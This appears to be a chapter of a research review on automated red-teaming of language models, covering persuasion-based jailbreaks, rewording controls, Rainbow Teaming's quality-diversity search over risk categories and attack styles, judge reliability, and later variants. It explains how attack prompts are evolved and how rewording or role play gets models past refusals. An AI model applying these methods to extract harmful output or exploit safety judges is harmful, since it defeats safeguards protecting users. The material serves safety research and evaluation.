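*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested more capable models with a single technique, in which someone makes a large request, is turned down, and then asks for something smaller. In the original 1975 field experiment, the technique raised people's compliance from 16.7% to 50.0%. Zeng and colleagues' list includes it, but their single-message prompts involved no refusal. Jordan made the smaller request only after each model had refused the larger one.

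The smaller requests were awkward but not dangerous. Each of 60 questions asked the model to name one institution of a certain kind that, in its opinion, deserved a particular criticism. The larger requests were for a complete ranking, a statement that the ranking was objectively correct, and an insult for anyone who disagreed.

After refusing the larger request, Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller one 65.8% of the time, up from 29.3% when asked directly. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 also became more compliant. Compliance fell for GPT-5.6 Sol (from 58.8% to 43.3%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (from 24.7% to 1.7%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 29.8% to 13.8%). GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change. Jordan also tried the technique on public benchmark requests that the models sometimes refused, and it did not significantly increase compliance in any of the six models tested.

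In an additional control, the model first answered an ordinary factual question on the same topic, and compliance with the small request fell on all nine models. Using this control as the baseline would have made door-in-the-face look effective on several models where it backfired.

### What else changes when a request is reworded

In the bookshop example, a version using logical appeal might explain that the customer's relative is anxious and ask whether the novel's ending would upset her. This version is longer, has a kinder purpose, and no longer quite asks for the ending. If the chatbot says that the last chapter is sad, it has answered the new question without giving away the plot. If it names the murderer, that may be only because the question no longer looked like the one it was told to refuse. Neither reply shows that the argument persuaded it.

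The rewordings in *IndicSafeEval* have this problem. In the paper's worked example, the original question is how the user can avoid being caught doing something illegal. All six persuasive versions are about what other people do, or what a character in a play does. Mondal and colleagues checked that the examples guiding GPT-5.1 kept the original meaning, and the subject is the same, but asking how something happens is different from asking for help doing it, and many policies treat the two differently. The study also counts a reply as a success if it breaks the rules for the relevant risk category, even if it doesn't answer the original question.

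Jordan measured how much such a change can achieve without any persuasion. The test used 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or a script. A language model rewrote each request to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The target model then answered on all four attempts in 263 cases, compared with about 29 expected by chance if the rewriting had made no difference. The original requests came from benign and controversial sets, so the result may not hold for the most harmful requests, which were not tested. The rewrites also changed the wording, not just the thing requested. Jordan notes that the control for this, a paraphrase that still asks for the same thing, has not yet been run.

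Several controls can help separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of changing the request. Meincke and colleagues matched the length and tone of the two prompts, which rules out the possibility that any longer or friendlier message would work. Both Zeng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues had the judge score the reply against the original request, which excludes replies that answer only a milder question. This scoring cannot show why the model gave a harmful reply, because a full answer to the original request counts as a success whether an argument persuaded the model or the new wording hid the request's purpose.

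A neutral paraphrase addresses that gap. The same language model rewords the same request with no persuasive technique, and the overall gain then splits into two parts:

persuasive − plain = (neutral − plain) + (persuasive − neutral),

where each term is a success rate. The first bracket is the effect of rewording as such, and the second is what the technique adds.

| Study | What it compares the persuasive prompt with | What the judge or metric checks |
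|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Plain requests and other attacks | The original request |
| Zhang and colleagues | Plain requests and other attacks | The original request |
| Mondal and colleagues | Plain requests | The rules for the risk category |
| Meincke and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | Prompts of similar length, tone and context | The request, the same in both prompts |
| Jordan | The same request, asked directly or after other openings | The request, the same in all conversations |

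None of these comparisons uses a neutral paraphrase, and the closest example comes from a different task. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, had a language model reword factual claims with 15 persuasion techniques and tested them on classifiers that label claims true or false. The same language model also wrote neutral paraphrases, and the persuasive versions were on average less than 1.5 tokens longer than the originals. On one set of claims, a classifier given the relevant evidence was right 94.3% of the time. Neutral paraphrasing lowered this to 91.2% and persuasion to 76.4%. Rewording alone therefore accounts for 3.1 of the 17.9 points lost, and the persuasion techniques account for the other 14.8.

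The pattern of the classifier's mistakes weakens this evidence for persuasion. The classifier accepted only 7% of the false claims it had previously caught, but it rejected 39% of the true claims it had previously accepted. Persuasive language should make a true claim more believable, or at least no less so. Obfuscation was the most effective technique for getting false claims accepted, at 38%, compared with 7% for appeals to authority. It replaces exact dates and names with vague ones, so the evidence no longer plainly contradicts the claim. Most of the errors therefore seem to come from a poorer match between claim and evidence. A neutral paraphrase is a necessary control, but it does not isolate the effect of persuasion if the technique itself removes information.

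### Learned human responses or gaps in safety training

Meincke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that models have learned human responses to persuasion. Their training text contains many passages in which people defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more leniently than strangers, so a model trained to predict it learns what usually follows these cues. Later in training, human raters reward polite and cooperative answers. The matched prompts are the best evidence for this view, because compliance rises even though the request stays equally blunt.

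The details fit this explanation less well. The effects in the 2025 experiment were about ten times as large as is typical in social science. In Jordan's experiment, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed to the direct questions at similar rates and then moved in opposite directions. Both presumably learned from large amounts of human writing, so their later training probably explains more of the difference. A social cue can also carry information. A request from a famous scientist is weaker evidence of bad intent than the same request from a stranger, so a model that treats them differently may be too trusting about who is asking, rather than responding to social pressure.

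The alternative explanation is that safety training covers blunt requests better than indirect ones. On this view, models learn to refuse requests that resemble their training examples, and persuasion is one of many ways to make a request look different. Jordan's 263 rewrites support this explanation, as does the early success of translating requests into rare languages, since translation adds no argument. Jordan also cites Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion's study of whether refusal training carries over to past-tense requests as evidence that rephrasing a request can change whether a model refuses it, even when its content stays the same. The summarising defence that Zeng and colleagues tested fits both explanations, because a summary removes the appeal and restores the blunt wording.

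Both explanations are probably partly right. In the 2026 experiment, a social cue had an effect of roughly 10 to 20 points on three of the smaller commercial models, for requests that the model already refused only some of the time. The larger gains from full rewrites, such as the 39 points on Qwen3, were measured without a comparable control, and most of each gain could come from changes to the request itself. A crossed design would give a clearer answer. It would test the same requests in blunt and indirect wording, each with and without an appeal, and a judge would score every reply against the original request.

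If models respond to persuasion as people do, research on human influence is a good guide to where they will fail. If the jailbreaks succeed mainly because the requests are indirect, the 40 borrowed techniques are ways of being indirect, and a list with no basis in psychology might serve an attacker just as well.

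## How does a grid of risk categories and attack styles guide the search?

In Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and colleagues cross ten risk categories, such as fraud, self-harm and cybercrime, with ten attack styles, and the program tries to find a working prompt for each of the 100 cells. The styles are slang, technical terms, role play, authority manipulation, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals, historical scenarios and uncommon dialects. This list draws little on psychology. Only authority manipulation and emotional manipulation resemble the persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues, and most of the others change a request's wording or setting.

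The persuasion attack tries its techniques afresh for each request, without using earlier attempts to improve later ones. Rainbow Teaming keeps its best prompts and alters them to make new ones. This approach comes from quality-diversity search, a branch of evolutionary computation.

### Quality-diversity search and MAP-Elites

An ordinary optimiser looks for the single best solution to a problem. Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ in ways the user has chosen in advance. It uses a fitness function f, which gives each solution x a score, and a descriptor function d, which gives each solution a position z in a space of features. For every position z, the search tries to find

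the x that maximises f(x), subject to d(x) = z.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) illustrates this with robot design. If f is a robot's speed and d gives its height and weight, the search should return the fastest robot that is tall and heavy, the fastest that is tall and light, and so on. A designer can then see how speed varies with build, which the single fastest robot would not show.

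The MAP-Elites algorithm divides the space of features into a grid of cells. It generates some random solutions, measures each one's features and fitness, and places it in the matching cell. It then repeatedly picks a stored solution at random, makes an altered copy, and measures the copy. If the cell that matches the copy's features is empty or holds a less fit solution, the copy takes that cell. Each cell therefore holds the best solution found so far with those features, known as its elite.

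The altered copy often lands in a different cell from its parent, so progress in one part of the grid can help another. Mouret and Clune tested this on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns, with a grid based on the cost and modularity of the networks' connections. Most of the elites they sampled had a parent fairly close by on the grid, but the full ancestries of the four elites they traced passed through many regions. A search confined to one region might never have found those intermediate solutions, or "stepping stones". The paper is an early draft whose experiments the researchers meant to repeat, but the idea has been influential, and Rainbow Teaming depends on it.

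MAP-Elites doesn't guarantee a full grid. A robot with a certain height and weight may not exist, or the search may fail to find it. Mouret and Clune also point out that the algorithm is unnecessary if a program can move directly from one cell to the next, because it could then visit each cell in turn. This isn't possible in robot design, because nobody knows in advance which changes to a blueprint will produce a robot with the desired features.

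Before attacking language models, Samvelyan used MAP-Elites to find weaknesses in a program that plays simulated football. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2025) describes a grid that divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. For each cell, the search looked for a starting arrangement of players in which the program did worse than another, usually weaker program. It found positions where the program passed to offside teammates or shot into its own goal. The ball's position is easy to measure because its coordinates are part of the arrangement. An attack style has no coordinates, so Rainbow Teaming does not measure it.

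### The steps of Rainbow Teaming

In Rainbow Teaming the solutions are prompts, and the descriptor is a pair of labels, such as "fraud and scams" and "misspellings". An attacker model, called the mutator, first writes some prompts from scratch for the various risk categories and adapts them to the attack styles. Each later round then has seven steps:

1. The program picks a parent prompt from the archive, with every stored prompt equally likely.
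2. It picks a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompt has low fitness. Fitness is the probability that the classifier Llama Guard assigns to the target's response being unsafe.
3. The mutator rewrites the parent once for each axis of the grid, first to fit the destination's risk category and then to fit its attack style.
4. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
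5. The target responds to the new prompt.
6. A judge model compares this response with the response to the destination's current prompt and picks the more harmful one.
7. The prompt that produced the more harmful response takes the cell, or keeps it.

The first prompt that passes the fourth step goes into an empty cell. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters is both the mutator and the judge. Because language models tend to favour the response in one position, the judge compares each pair several times with the order swapped, and the majority verdict is used.

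Fitness affects only which cell is chosen as the destination. The judge selects the prompt that stays in the cell, so the cell's fitness can fall if Llama Guard rates the response to that prompt as less harmful than the response to the one it replaced.

### One round on a two-by-two grid

Suppose a quiz bot must not reveal an answer before the player has guessed. The archive is a grid of two question types, geography and film, and two attack styles, role play and misspellings. The question types take the place of risk categories. Each cell already holds a prompt, and the table shows its fitness.

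The simplest way to favour weak cells is to weight each one by 1 minus its fitness. The weights are then 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, which add up to 2.1, so the weakest cell's chance of being picked is 0.9 / 2.1, or about 43%. Rainbow Teaming uses an exponential rule. The last column shows this rule with weights of e^(−F/t), where F is the fitness and t, the "temperature", is 0.1.

| Cell | Fitness | Chance with weight 1 − F | Chance with weight e^(−F/0.1) |
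|---|---|---|---|
| Geography, role play | 0.9 | 5% | 0.02% |
| Geography, misspellings | 0.7 | 14% | 0.2% |
| Film, role play | 0.2 | 38% | 27% |
| Film, misspellings | 0.1 | 43% | 73% |

Suppose the program picks the geography prompt with role play as the parent, in which the player asks the bot to act as a teacher reading out the answers to a geography test. It then picks film and misspellings as the destination. The mutator's first rewrite changes the geography test to a film test, and its second adds spelling mistakes. The wording now differs enough from the parent's to pass the filter.

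The bot responds with the first letter of the film's title. The cell's old prompt had produced only a polite refusal, so the judge picks the new response, and the new prompt replaces the old one in the cell. If the new prompt's fitness is 0.4, the program will now choose this cell less often and concentrate on film questions with role play. The new prompt can also become a parent.

The search has reused a good idea from one cell to improve another, as intended. However, the new prompt still asks the bot to play a teacher, so it may succeed entirely because of role play, even though it is in the misspellings column.

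The exponential rule can also concentrate the search on a single cell. If 99 cells had a fitness of 0.9 and one had 0.1, the weak cell would receive about 97% of the draws. That is efficient if the cell needs only a little more effort, but wasteful if the target refuses every prompt in it.

This assumes that the exponent is negative. Samvelyan and colleagues print a positive exponent, which would send 88% of the draws in the quiz example to the strongest cell. The minus sign is probably just missing, because the main text and the comment beside the formula both describe a bias towards low fitness. Samvelyan's thesis has the same formula. Anyone who reimplements the method from the formula alone would bias the search towards high fitness instead.

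### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the main experiment for 2,000 rounds against four small open models and averaged the results over three runs. GPT-4 judged about 92% of the 100 final prompts successful against both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% successful against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Larger versions of Llama 2, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, were no safer, with success rates of at least 90%. All these models are now old, so the numbers are useful mainly for comparing versions of the method.

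The 92% applies to prompts that survived a long selection. Each round processes a batch of prompts. The paper gives the usual batch size as 16 in one place and 32 in another, so the mutator wrote 32,000 to 64,000 candidates in a run. The similarity filter removed about a quarter, which leaves roughly 240 to 490 queries to the target for each cell of the final grid. If every query had an independent 1% chance of success, 240 of them would produce at least one success in 91% of cells. A high final ASR therefore doesn't show that the typical candidate was effective. A run usually took about two days on a cluster where the team had access to between 128 and 256 high-end graphics processors.

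The prompts that remain in the archive keep working when the program sends them again, so their earlier success was not just luck. The test collected four new responses to each prompt and counted it as successful if at least one was harmful. By Llama Guard's classification, 90% to 96% of the prompts succeeded against the model they were written for.

Meta originally released Llama 2 with a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) that stressed safety, but withdrew it because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions. Restoring it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 92% to 51% as judged by GPT-4, and from 95% to 74% as judged by Llama Guard. A handwritten system prompt that stressed only helpfulness also cut the ASR judged by GPT-4, from 92% to 82%.

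Researchers have since used the method largely as a source of training prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on their own results, and Samvelyan reports that Meta used the method to test and improve the safety of Llama 3. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used a grid of ten risks by twelve styles and ran the search for 1,000 steps at a time until it had collected 800 prompts. Other researchers have changed the archive. *RainbowPlus* (2025), for example, stores several prompts in each cell.

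### Reusing prompts from other cells

Samvelyan and colleagues tested whether the archive helps by comparing the full method with two reduced versions on Llama 2. In one, the mutator ignored the stored prompts and wrote every candidate from scratch. In the other, it could rewrite a stored prompt only for that prompt's own cell. Everything else stayed the same, including the selection of the more harmful response. Both versions reached a lower ASR than the full method. The paper plots these results but doesn't give exact figures.

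The team used the method on a harmless task, finding trivia questions that a small Llama 2 model got wrong and a larger one got right. The grid sorted questions by topic, question word and length. The full search, which reused earlier questions, filled 97% of the cells, while writing every question from scratch filled 90% and left gaps mainly among the short questions. Reuse raised mean fitness from 0.79 to 0.91 and made the questions less repetitive. Starting from scratch also did worse in the football experiment, where it kept up at first and then fell behind.

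These comparisons help show that the MAP-Elites archive is useful in Rainbow Teaming because it gives the mutator successful prompts to start from. The mutator doesn't need the archive to reach a cell, since it can in principle write a prompt for any pair of labels. Mouret and Clune had said that an archive is unnecessary in that case, but writing from scratch, which is essentially the exhaustive search they had in mind, did worse.

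Reuse can spread near-copies of one very good prompt across the grid, because the attack styles overlap and a prompt that works in one cell may need only small changes to work in another. The filter in the fourth step is meant to prevent this. It discards a prompt if its BLEU score against its parent reaches 0.6. BLEU measures overlapping word sequences and was developed for machine translation.

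The next table compares runs with and without the filter. Self-BLEU measures how much the prompts in an archive overlap, and the compression ratio shows how far a standard program can shrink the text by removing repetition. Lower values of both indicate more varied wording.

| | ASR (GPT-4 as judge) | Self-BLEU | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 92% | 0.42 | 3.10 |
| Without the filter | 99% | 0.79 | 6.35 |

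Without the filter, ASR is seven points higher but the archive is less varied. A team that chose between the two versions by ASR alone would pick the one that fills its grid with near-copies, which would make poor training data. The lower ASR is a reasonable tradeoff for the variety that the filter adds.

Even so, the filter compares a prompt only with its parent, so it can keep a prompt that resembles its grandparent or another descendant of the same parent. And since BLEU compares wording, it can't detect when two prompts use the same trick in different words.

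### Transfer to other models

If the prompts exploit weaknesses that many models share, they should also work on models that took no part in the search. Samvelyan and colleagues tested the archives for each of the four models on the other three and on GPT-4o. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), counting a prompt as successful if Llama Guard classified any of four responses as harmful. Each row shows the model the search attacked, and the figures in brackets are for prompts tested on that same model.

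| Prompts found on | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | (95%) | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 | 36% | (90%) | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral | 1% | 10% | (96%) | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna | 3% | 16% | 93% | (93%) | 41% |

On average, the prompts kept about half of their original ASR on other models. Prompts found on the Llama models worked fairly well on every model, but those found on Mistral and Vicuna almost never worked on Llama 2. The Mistral archive, for example, had a 96% ASR on Mistral and 1% on Llama 2. A search against a weak model can stop improving once easy prompts succeed, so its archive may contain little that works on a stronger one. A nearly full grid therefore reflects the choice of target model at least as much as the quality of the attack.

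The paper concludes from the 66% rate on GPT-4o that open and closed models do not differ significantly. One closed model is weak evidence for this, particularly as the other three archives had rates of 12%, 41% and 48% on GPT-4o.

### The unchecked cell labels

MAP-Elites measures each new solution and stores it in the matching cell. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first, has the mutator write a prompt for it, and stores the result there. In the notation above, Rainbow Teaming assumes that d(x) = z without computing d(x).

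Samvelyan and colleagues give sensible reasons for this choice. A classifier that assigned prompts to cells would make its own mistakes. Without an assigned cell, the mutator might also miss whole categories, and the program could waste rounds on cells that already have a good prompt. But the choice means that the grid's labels describe the instructions given to the mutator. If the mutator doesn't follow an instruction, the program does not move the prompt to another cell.

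Llama Guard partly checks the risk labels when it scores the final prompts after the search, because it counts a success only if the response violates the cell's risk category. Llama 2 archives scored 95% on this test, so most of the responses were harmful in roughly the intended way. There is no such test for the attack styles, and the judge can't check them because it is given only the two responses, not the prompts that produced them.

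Selection could make mislabelled prompts more common. Suppose that 10% of the candidates for the misspellings column contain no real misspellings, and that these are three times as likely to win their comparison because the target can read them more easily. Their share of the winners would be

(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 25%.

The numbers are invented, and the bias could run the other way if the styles help the attack. The calculation shows why checking how well the mutator follows instructions before the search begins would not be enough. Zeng and colleagues checked their rewordings for the intended technique, but they sampled from all the prompts in a scan rather than from prompts that had been selected by competition.

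The run without the similarity filter is the best evidence that labels alone don't produce variety. Every cell had a different pair of labels, and the mutator received the same instructions as before, but the prompts in the archive largely repeated one another. The filter made the wording more varied but didn't make the labels more accurate.

In work on robots and other physical designs, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the best solutions in different cells tend to have a lot in common, even when the cells are far apart. A grid can therefore be evenly filled although the underlying designs are not evenly spread. If the same holds for prompts, the strongest ones in many columns would share an ingredient that the grid doesn't record, such as the teacher in the quiz example.

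A grid with a working prompt in every cell may contain far fewer than 100 distinct attacks. Even if every label were correct, it would contain only ten attack styles, each applied to ten risks. The actual number of distinct attacks is unknown because Samvelyan and colleagues don't report how often the style labels are correct.

One remedy is to return to measuring each prompt's risk category and attack style. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama Guard 3 to identify the category and a general-purpose language model to identify the style, then stores the prompt under those labels. It also adds an eleventh style, the straightforward request, for prompts that don't disguise anything. Rainbow Teaming has no cell for these, so a prompt that no longer uses its assigned tactic stays in that tactic's column. But a classifier that must choose one style will still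 struggle with a prompt that combines two, such as a misspelt role play, and the researchers report that no specialised model for recognising attack styles existed.

A more direct test is to remove the tactic and send the prompt again. In the quiz example, this means correcting the spelling. If the bot still gives away the first letter, the misspellings contributed nothing, however a classifier would label the prompt. With 100 prompts in an archive, a team could test every cell this way.

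### How the judge changes the result

In the main experiment, the mutator could generate any request within a risk category such as fraud, so the search could end on whichever request the target would answer. JailbreakBench instead fixes the requests by specifying 100 harmful behaviours. Samvelyan and colleagues combined them with the ten attack styles to produce 1,000 prompts, and sampled four responses to each. A prompt succeeded if at least one response was harmful.

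Llama Guard labelled 66 of the 1,000 prompts as successes, while the benchmark's own classifier labelled eight. The table shows the number of behaviours, out of 100, on which each attack succeeded at least once. The first version of PAIR is the one Chao and colleagues published, and the second uses Rainbow Teaming's mutator as its attacker model.

| Judge | PAIR, as published | PAIR, same mutator | Rainbow Teaming |
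|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's classifier | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Llama Guard | not reported | 11 | 41 |

Rainbow Teaming comes first under both judges, but it leads the published PAIR by only three behaviours. The table also compares finished prompts without matching the number of queries. Rainbow Teaming probably used many more queries, since it processed 64 candidates per round in this experiment.

Even under the more lenient judge, the ASR is 6.6%, far below the 92% in the main experiment. Some of this gap must come from fixing the requests, since the mutator could no longer choose easy ones. The grid was also ten times larger. The method looks much weaker when someone else chooses the goals, and Samvelyan and colleagues themselves say it is less suited to producing a prompt for a specific behaviour.

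Nobody labelled these responses by hand, so it is unclear which judge was right. False alarms by Llama Guard seem the likelier cause of most of the difference. If all 66 successes Llama Guard counted were genuine, the benchmark's classifier would have missed 88% of them. When Chao and colleagues compared six judges for JailbreakBench, Llama Guard was the only one that missed more than 13% of harmful responses. Each prompt had four chances to trigger a false alarm, so a false-alarm rate of about 1.5% per response would be enough to produce the other 58 successes.

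This problem is worse when successes are rare. If 92% of prompts work, a judge has few failures to mistake for successes, but if fewer than 1% work, nearly every response is a possible false alarm. This may be why the judges appeared to agree well with people in another check. Four of the paper's authors labelled responses to 100 prompts from the main experiments and considered 70% of them harmful, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. Each model agreed with the human labels about as often as the humans agreed with one another. That supports using the models to score the main results, but not a test in which nearly every attack fails.

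Later comparisons with human labels confirm that the size of the error depends on the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 labelled responses. A dedicated safety classifier found 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of those it flagged were harmful, so it reported about 17% too many successes (97.4 / 83.5 ≈ 1.17). Three general-purpose models were also usually right when they flagged a response, but they found between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. The model that found only 6% would therefore report an ASR less than a tenth of the true one.

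A judge's errors can change the ranking of models unless they are the same for every model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak whose ASR was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models.

In Rainbow Teaming the judge also shapes the attack, because it picks which prompts survive and become parents. The search can therefore end up exploiting the judge's mistakes, a problem Mazeika and colleagues warned of. Samvelyan and colleagues saw signs of this when they replaced the judge's comparisons with Llama Guard's score. The new version did better when evaluated by Llama Guard but worse when evaluated by GPT-4. It also soon stopped improving, because the score can't exceed 1 and many prompts had reached that limit. Comparisons have no such limit, since a judge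 can still pick the more harmful of two responses when both are very harmful.

Pairwise comparison reduces the problem, but the judge's criteria for harm can still be wrong. The choice matters beyond this paper because other teams reuse its materials. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), for example, takes its judge's instructions from Rainbow Teaming.

A separate experiment on requests for insecure code and help with cyberattacks gives the clearest comparison between the automated judge and human experts. The same kind of two-model judge selected prompts during the search and scored them afterward. The search filled the whole grid, and the judge measured an ASR of 100% on all four target models. Human experts who reviewed one run put the rate at 92% and 94% for the two smaller models and 80% for both larger ones.

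## What do better grids and longer lists of tactics add?

Since Rainbow Teaming, some researchers have kept its ten attack styles, or nearly the same list, and tried to search the grid more efficiently. Others have replaced the list with thousands of tactics. A more efficient search can find working prompts sooner or in more cells, but only a longer list can add tactics that the ten styles leave out.

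### Ranking candidates and remembering earlier ones

*Ferret* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2024) adds a selection step to each round of Rainbow Teaming. The mutator writes several new prompts instead of one, and the program discards those that don't fit the intended category. A scoring function ranks the rest by potential harm, and the highest-ranked prompt competes for the cell. The team tried three scoring functions: Llama Guard, a general-purpose language model, and a reward model (a model trained to rate responses).

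With the reward model, Ferret reached an ASR of 95% in tests on two Llama models, which Pala and colleagues describe as 46% higher than Rainbow Teaming's. They also report that Ferret took 15.2% less time than the baseline to reach 90%. These two comparisons can hardly share a baseline. Whether "46%" means percentage points or a relative increase, Rainbow Teaming's ASR was at most 65% in the first comparison, so that run never reached 90%. Pala and colleagues presumably measured the time saving against a stronger version of the baseline. The time saving is a much smaller gain than the headline figure suggests, but it is the better guide to efficiency because a round of Ferret involves more work than a round of Rainbow Teaming.

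*Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) gives the mutator a memory. Rainbow Teaming discards a prompt when a stronger one replaces it. Ruby Teaming keeps the three most recent winning prompts for each cell, along with a critic model's comments on how well each one drew out the intended kind of harm. The mutator receives both when it next rewrites a prompt for that cell. In the quiz example, the critic might point out that the teacher role got the bot to reveal only the first letter of the film's title.

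The test used one target, Llama 2 7B, and a grid of eleven risk categories by ten attack styles. Ruby Teaming reached an ASR of 74% and Rainbow Teaming 54%, as judged by Llama Guard 2. Both ran for 3,000 rounds with one new prompt per round, so they sent the target about the same number of queries, although Ruby Teaming also needed the critic.

In a grid of 110 cells, those rates correspond to 81 and 59 working prompts. Of the 22 extra prompts, 13 came from two risk categories, privacy and specialised advice. Five categories showed no change. Specialised advice includes topics such as finance and medicine, where a reply can break the rules without doing much harm, as with the share tips in Zeng and colleagues' scan.

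Toh and colleagues also report more diversity, based on indices of how evenly the successes are spread. One of these, Shannon's evenness index, is

−(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln 11,

where pᵢ is the fraction of all successes that fall in risk category i. It equals 1 if every category has the same number of successes. Ruby Teaming scored 0.95 and Rainbow Teaming 0.89. The index ignores attack styles and wording, so an archive that used the same trick in all eleven categories could still get a perfect score.

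The gain may also be less stable than it appears from a single figure. After 1,000 rounds, the ASR was 62% with a memory of two prompts, 65% with three and 49% with four. Nothing obvious explains why remembering a fourth prompt would lower the ASR by 16 points, so some of the drop may be chance variation between runs. When Wang and colleagues later ran Ruby Teaming five times on the model Qwen2.5, it filled an average of 54% of cells, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

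Rainbow Teaming did much worse in this test than in the original paper, where about 92% to 95% of its final prompts worked on the same target. Toh and colleagues attribute this mainly to their mutator, which has a tenth as many parameters as the original one. Their result therefore shows that memory can help a weak mutator, though a stronger one may benefit less.

### Several prompts in each cell

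*RainbowPlus* removes the competition for cells by keeping every new prompt whose fitness a judge scores above 0.6. This is faster than comparing each candidate with every prompt already in the cell, and it gives the search many more parents to choose from.

The main experiment ran for 1,000 rounds against four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Rainbow Teaming keeps a single prompt per cell, so for comparison the researchers also scored reduced archives that kept only the prompt with the median or the best fitness in each cell. The table gives the ASR for archives that started from one of six datasets of harmful questions.

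| Target | Rainbow Teaming | RainbowPlus, median prompt | RainbowPlus, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 36% | 73% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 6% | 78% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 29% | 77% | 91% |
| Ministral (8B) | 54% | 92% | 96% |

Choosing the best prompt in each cell instead of the median one adds 4 to 16 points. Even the median prompts did far better than Rainbow Teaming's, so the advantage doesn't depend on picking the best from a large collection.

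RainbowPlus and Rainbow Teaming may also have had different search budgets. RainbowPlus generates 20 candidates per round, or up to 20,000 in a run, so the same number of rounds doesn't guarantee the same number of queries. Running times don't show whether the budgets were equal either, since RainbowPlus was faster than Rainbow Teaming on Llama and Qwen2.5 and slower on the other two models.

The Gemma baseline looks especially weak. Rainbow Teaming finished its 1,000 rounds on Gemma in 1.2 hours, compared with 14.8 hours on Llama, and its ASR was between 3% and 14% across the six datasets. When Wang and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming on the same model, it filled 66% of a larger grid, and the average probability of harm in the filled cells was about 0.5. The set-ups differ, but the low baseline probably reflects how this version of Rainbow Teaming was configured more than any limit of the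 method.

The paper also claims 100 times more unique prompts than Rainbow Teaming, for example 10,418 against 100 on Ministral. This is because Rainbow Teaming's grid has room for only 100. The two methods' prompts were about equally varied in wording, but the researchers measured this on only one prompt per cell because the calculation was too slow for the full archive, so it's unclear how much the other 10,000 prompts repeat one another.

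The judge is also a concern, because a small version of Llama Guard 3 selected the prompts and a larger version measured the ASR. The paper calls the larger one independent, but two classifiers from the same family are likely to share some mistakes, and the search will have collected prompts that exploit them. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a general risk of automated red-teaming.

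A second experiment used a fixed set of 400 HarmBench requests, with up to ten candidate prompts for each. RainbowPlus had an average ASR of 81.1% across twelve models, compared with 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own library of strategies. Nearly all of that lead comes from one old model, Llama 2, on which RainbowPlus scored 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo 36.3%. The researchers copied AutoDAN-Turbo's results on the ten open models from earlier papers, but ran both attacks themselves on the two commercial models. There, RainbowPlus was slightly ahead on GPT-4o mini (29.0% to 26.8%) and well behind on GPT-4.1 nano (6.0% to 20.5%). The researchers suggest that it did worse on the more robust model because it had no warm-up phase for refining its approach. They also list choosing risk categories and attack styles by hand as a limitation, because it makes the method slow to adapt to attacks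 outside the taxonomy.

### Training attackers for particular cells

The methods above prompt an existing language model to write attacks. Wang and colleagues train new attackers to produce prompts for specified cells, an approach they call Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (QDRT). They evaluate it with two measures of the resulting archive. If r is the probability that Llama Guard 3 assigns to a response being unsafe, then

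QD-Score = the sum of r over all filled cells, and

coverage = the number of filled cells divided by the number of all cells.

A cell counts as filled once classifiers assign a prompt to it, whether or not the attack works. Suppose three of the four cells in the quiz grid hold prompts with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the fourth is empty. The QD-Score is 1.8 and coverage is 75%. Adding a nearly useless prompt with a score of 0.05 to the fourth cell would raise coverage to 100%, but the QD-Score only to 1.85.

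During training, the program picks a cell and has an attacker write a prompt to match it. The reward is the probability that the response is unsafe, multiplied by the probability that it falls in the intended risk category and the probability that the prompt uses the intended attack style. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the reward is 0.36. If the last probability drops to 0.1 because the prompt shows little sign of the intended style, the reward falls to 0.072. Rainbow Teaming has no such penalty for prompts that don't match their labels.

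QDRT trains four attackers, all based on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Each is assigned some of the attack styles, and the program periodically reassigns them according to which styles each attacker produces most often. The attackers also learn from an archive of earlier prompts, sorted by cell, so that common styles don't crowd out rare ones.

The next table gives the QD-Score, out of a possible 154, followed by coverage. GFlowNets trains a single attacker to produce prompts in proportion to their reward, and measures variety by the meaning of the text instead of by cells.

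| Method | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1, 40% | 53.2, 66% | 60.0, 46% |
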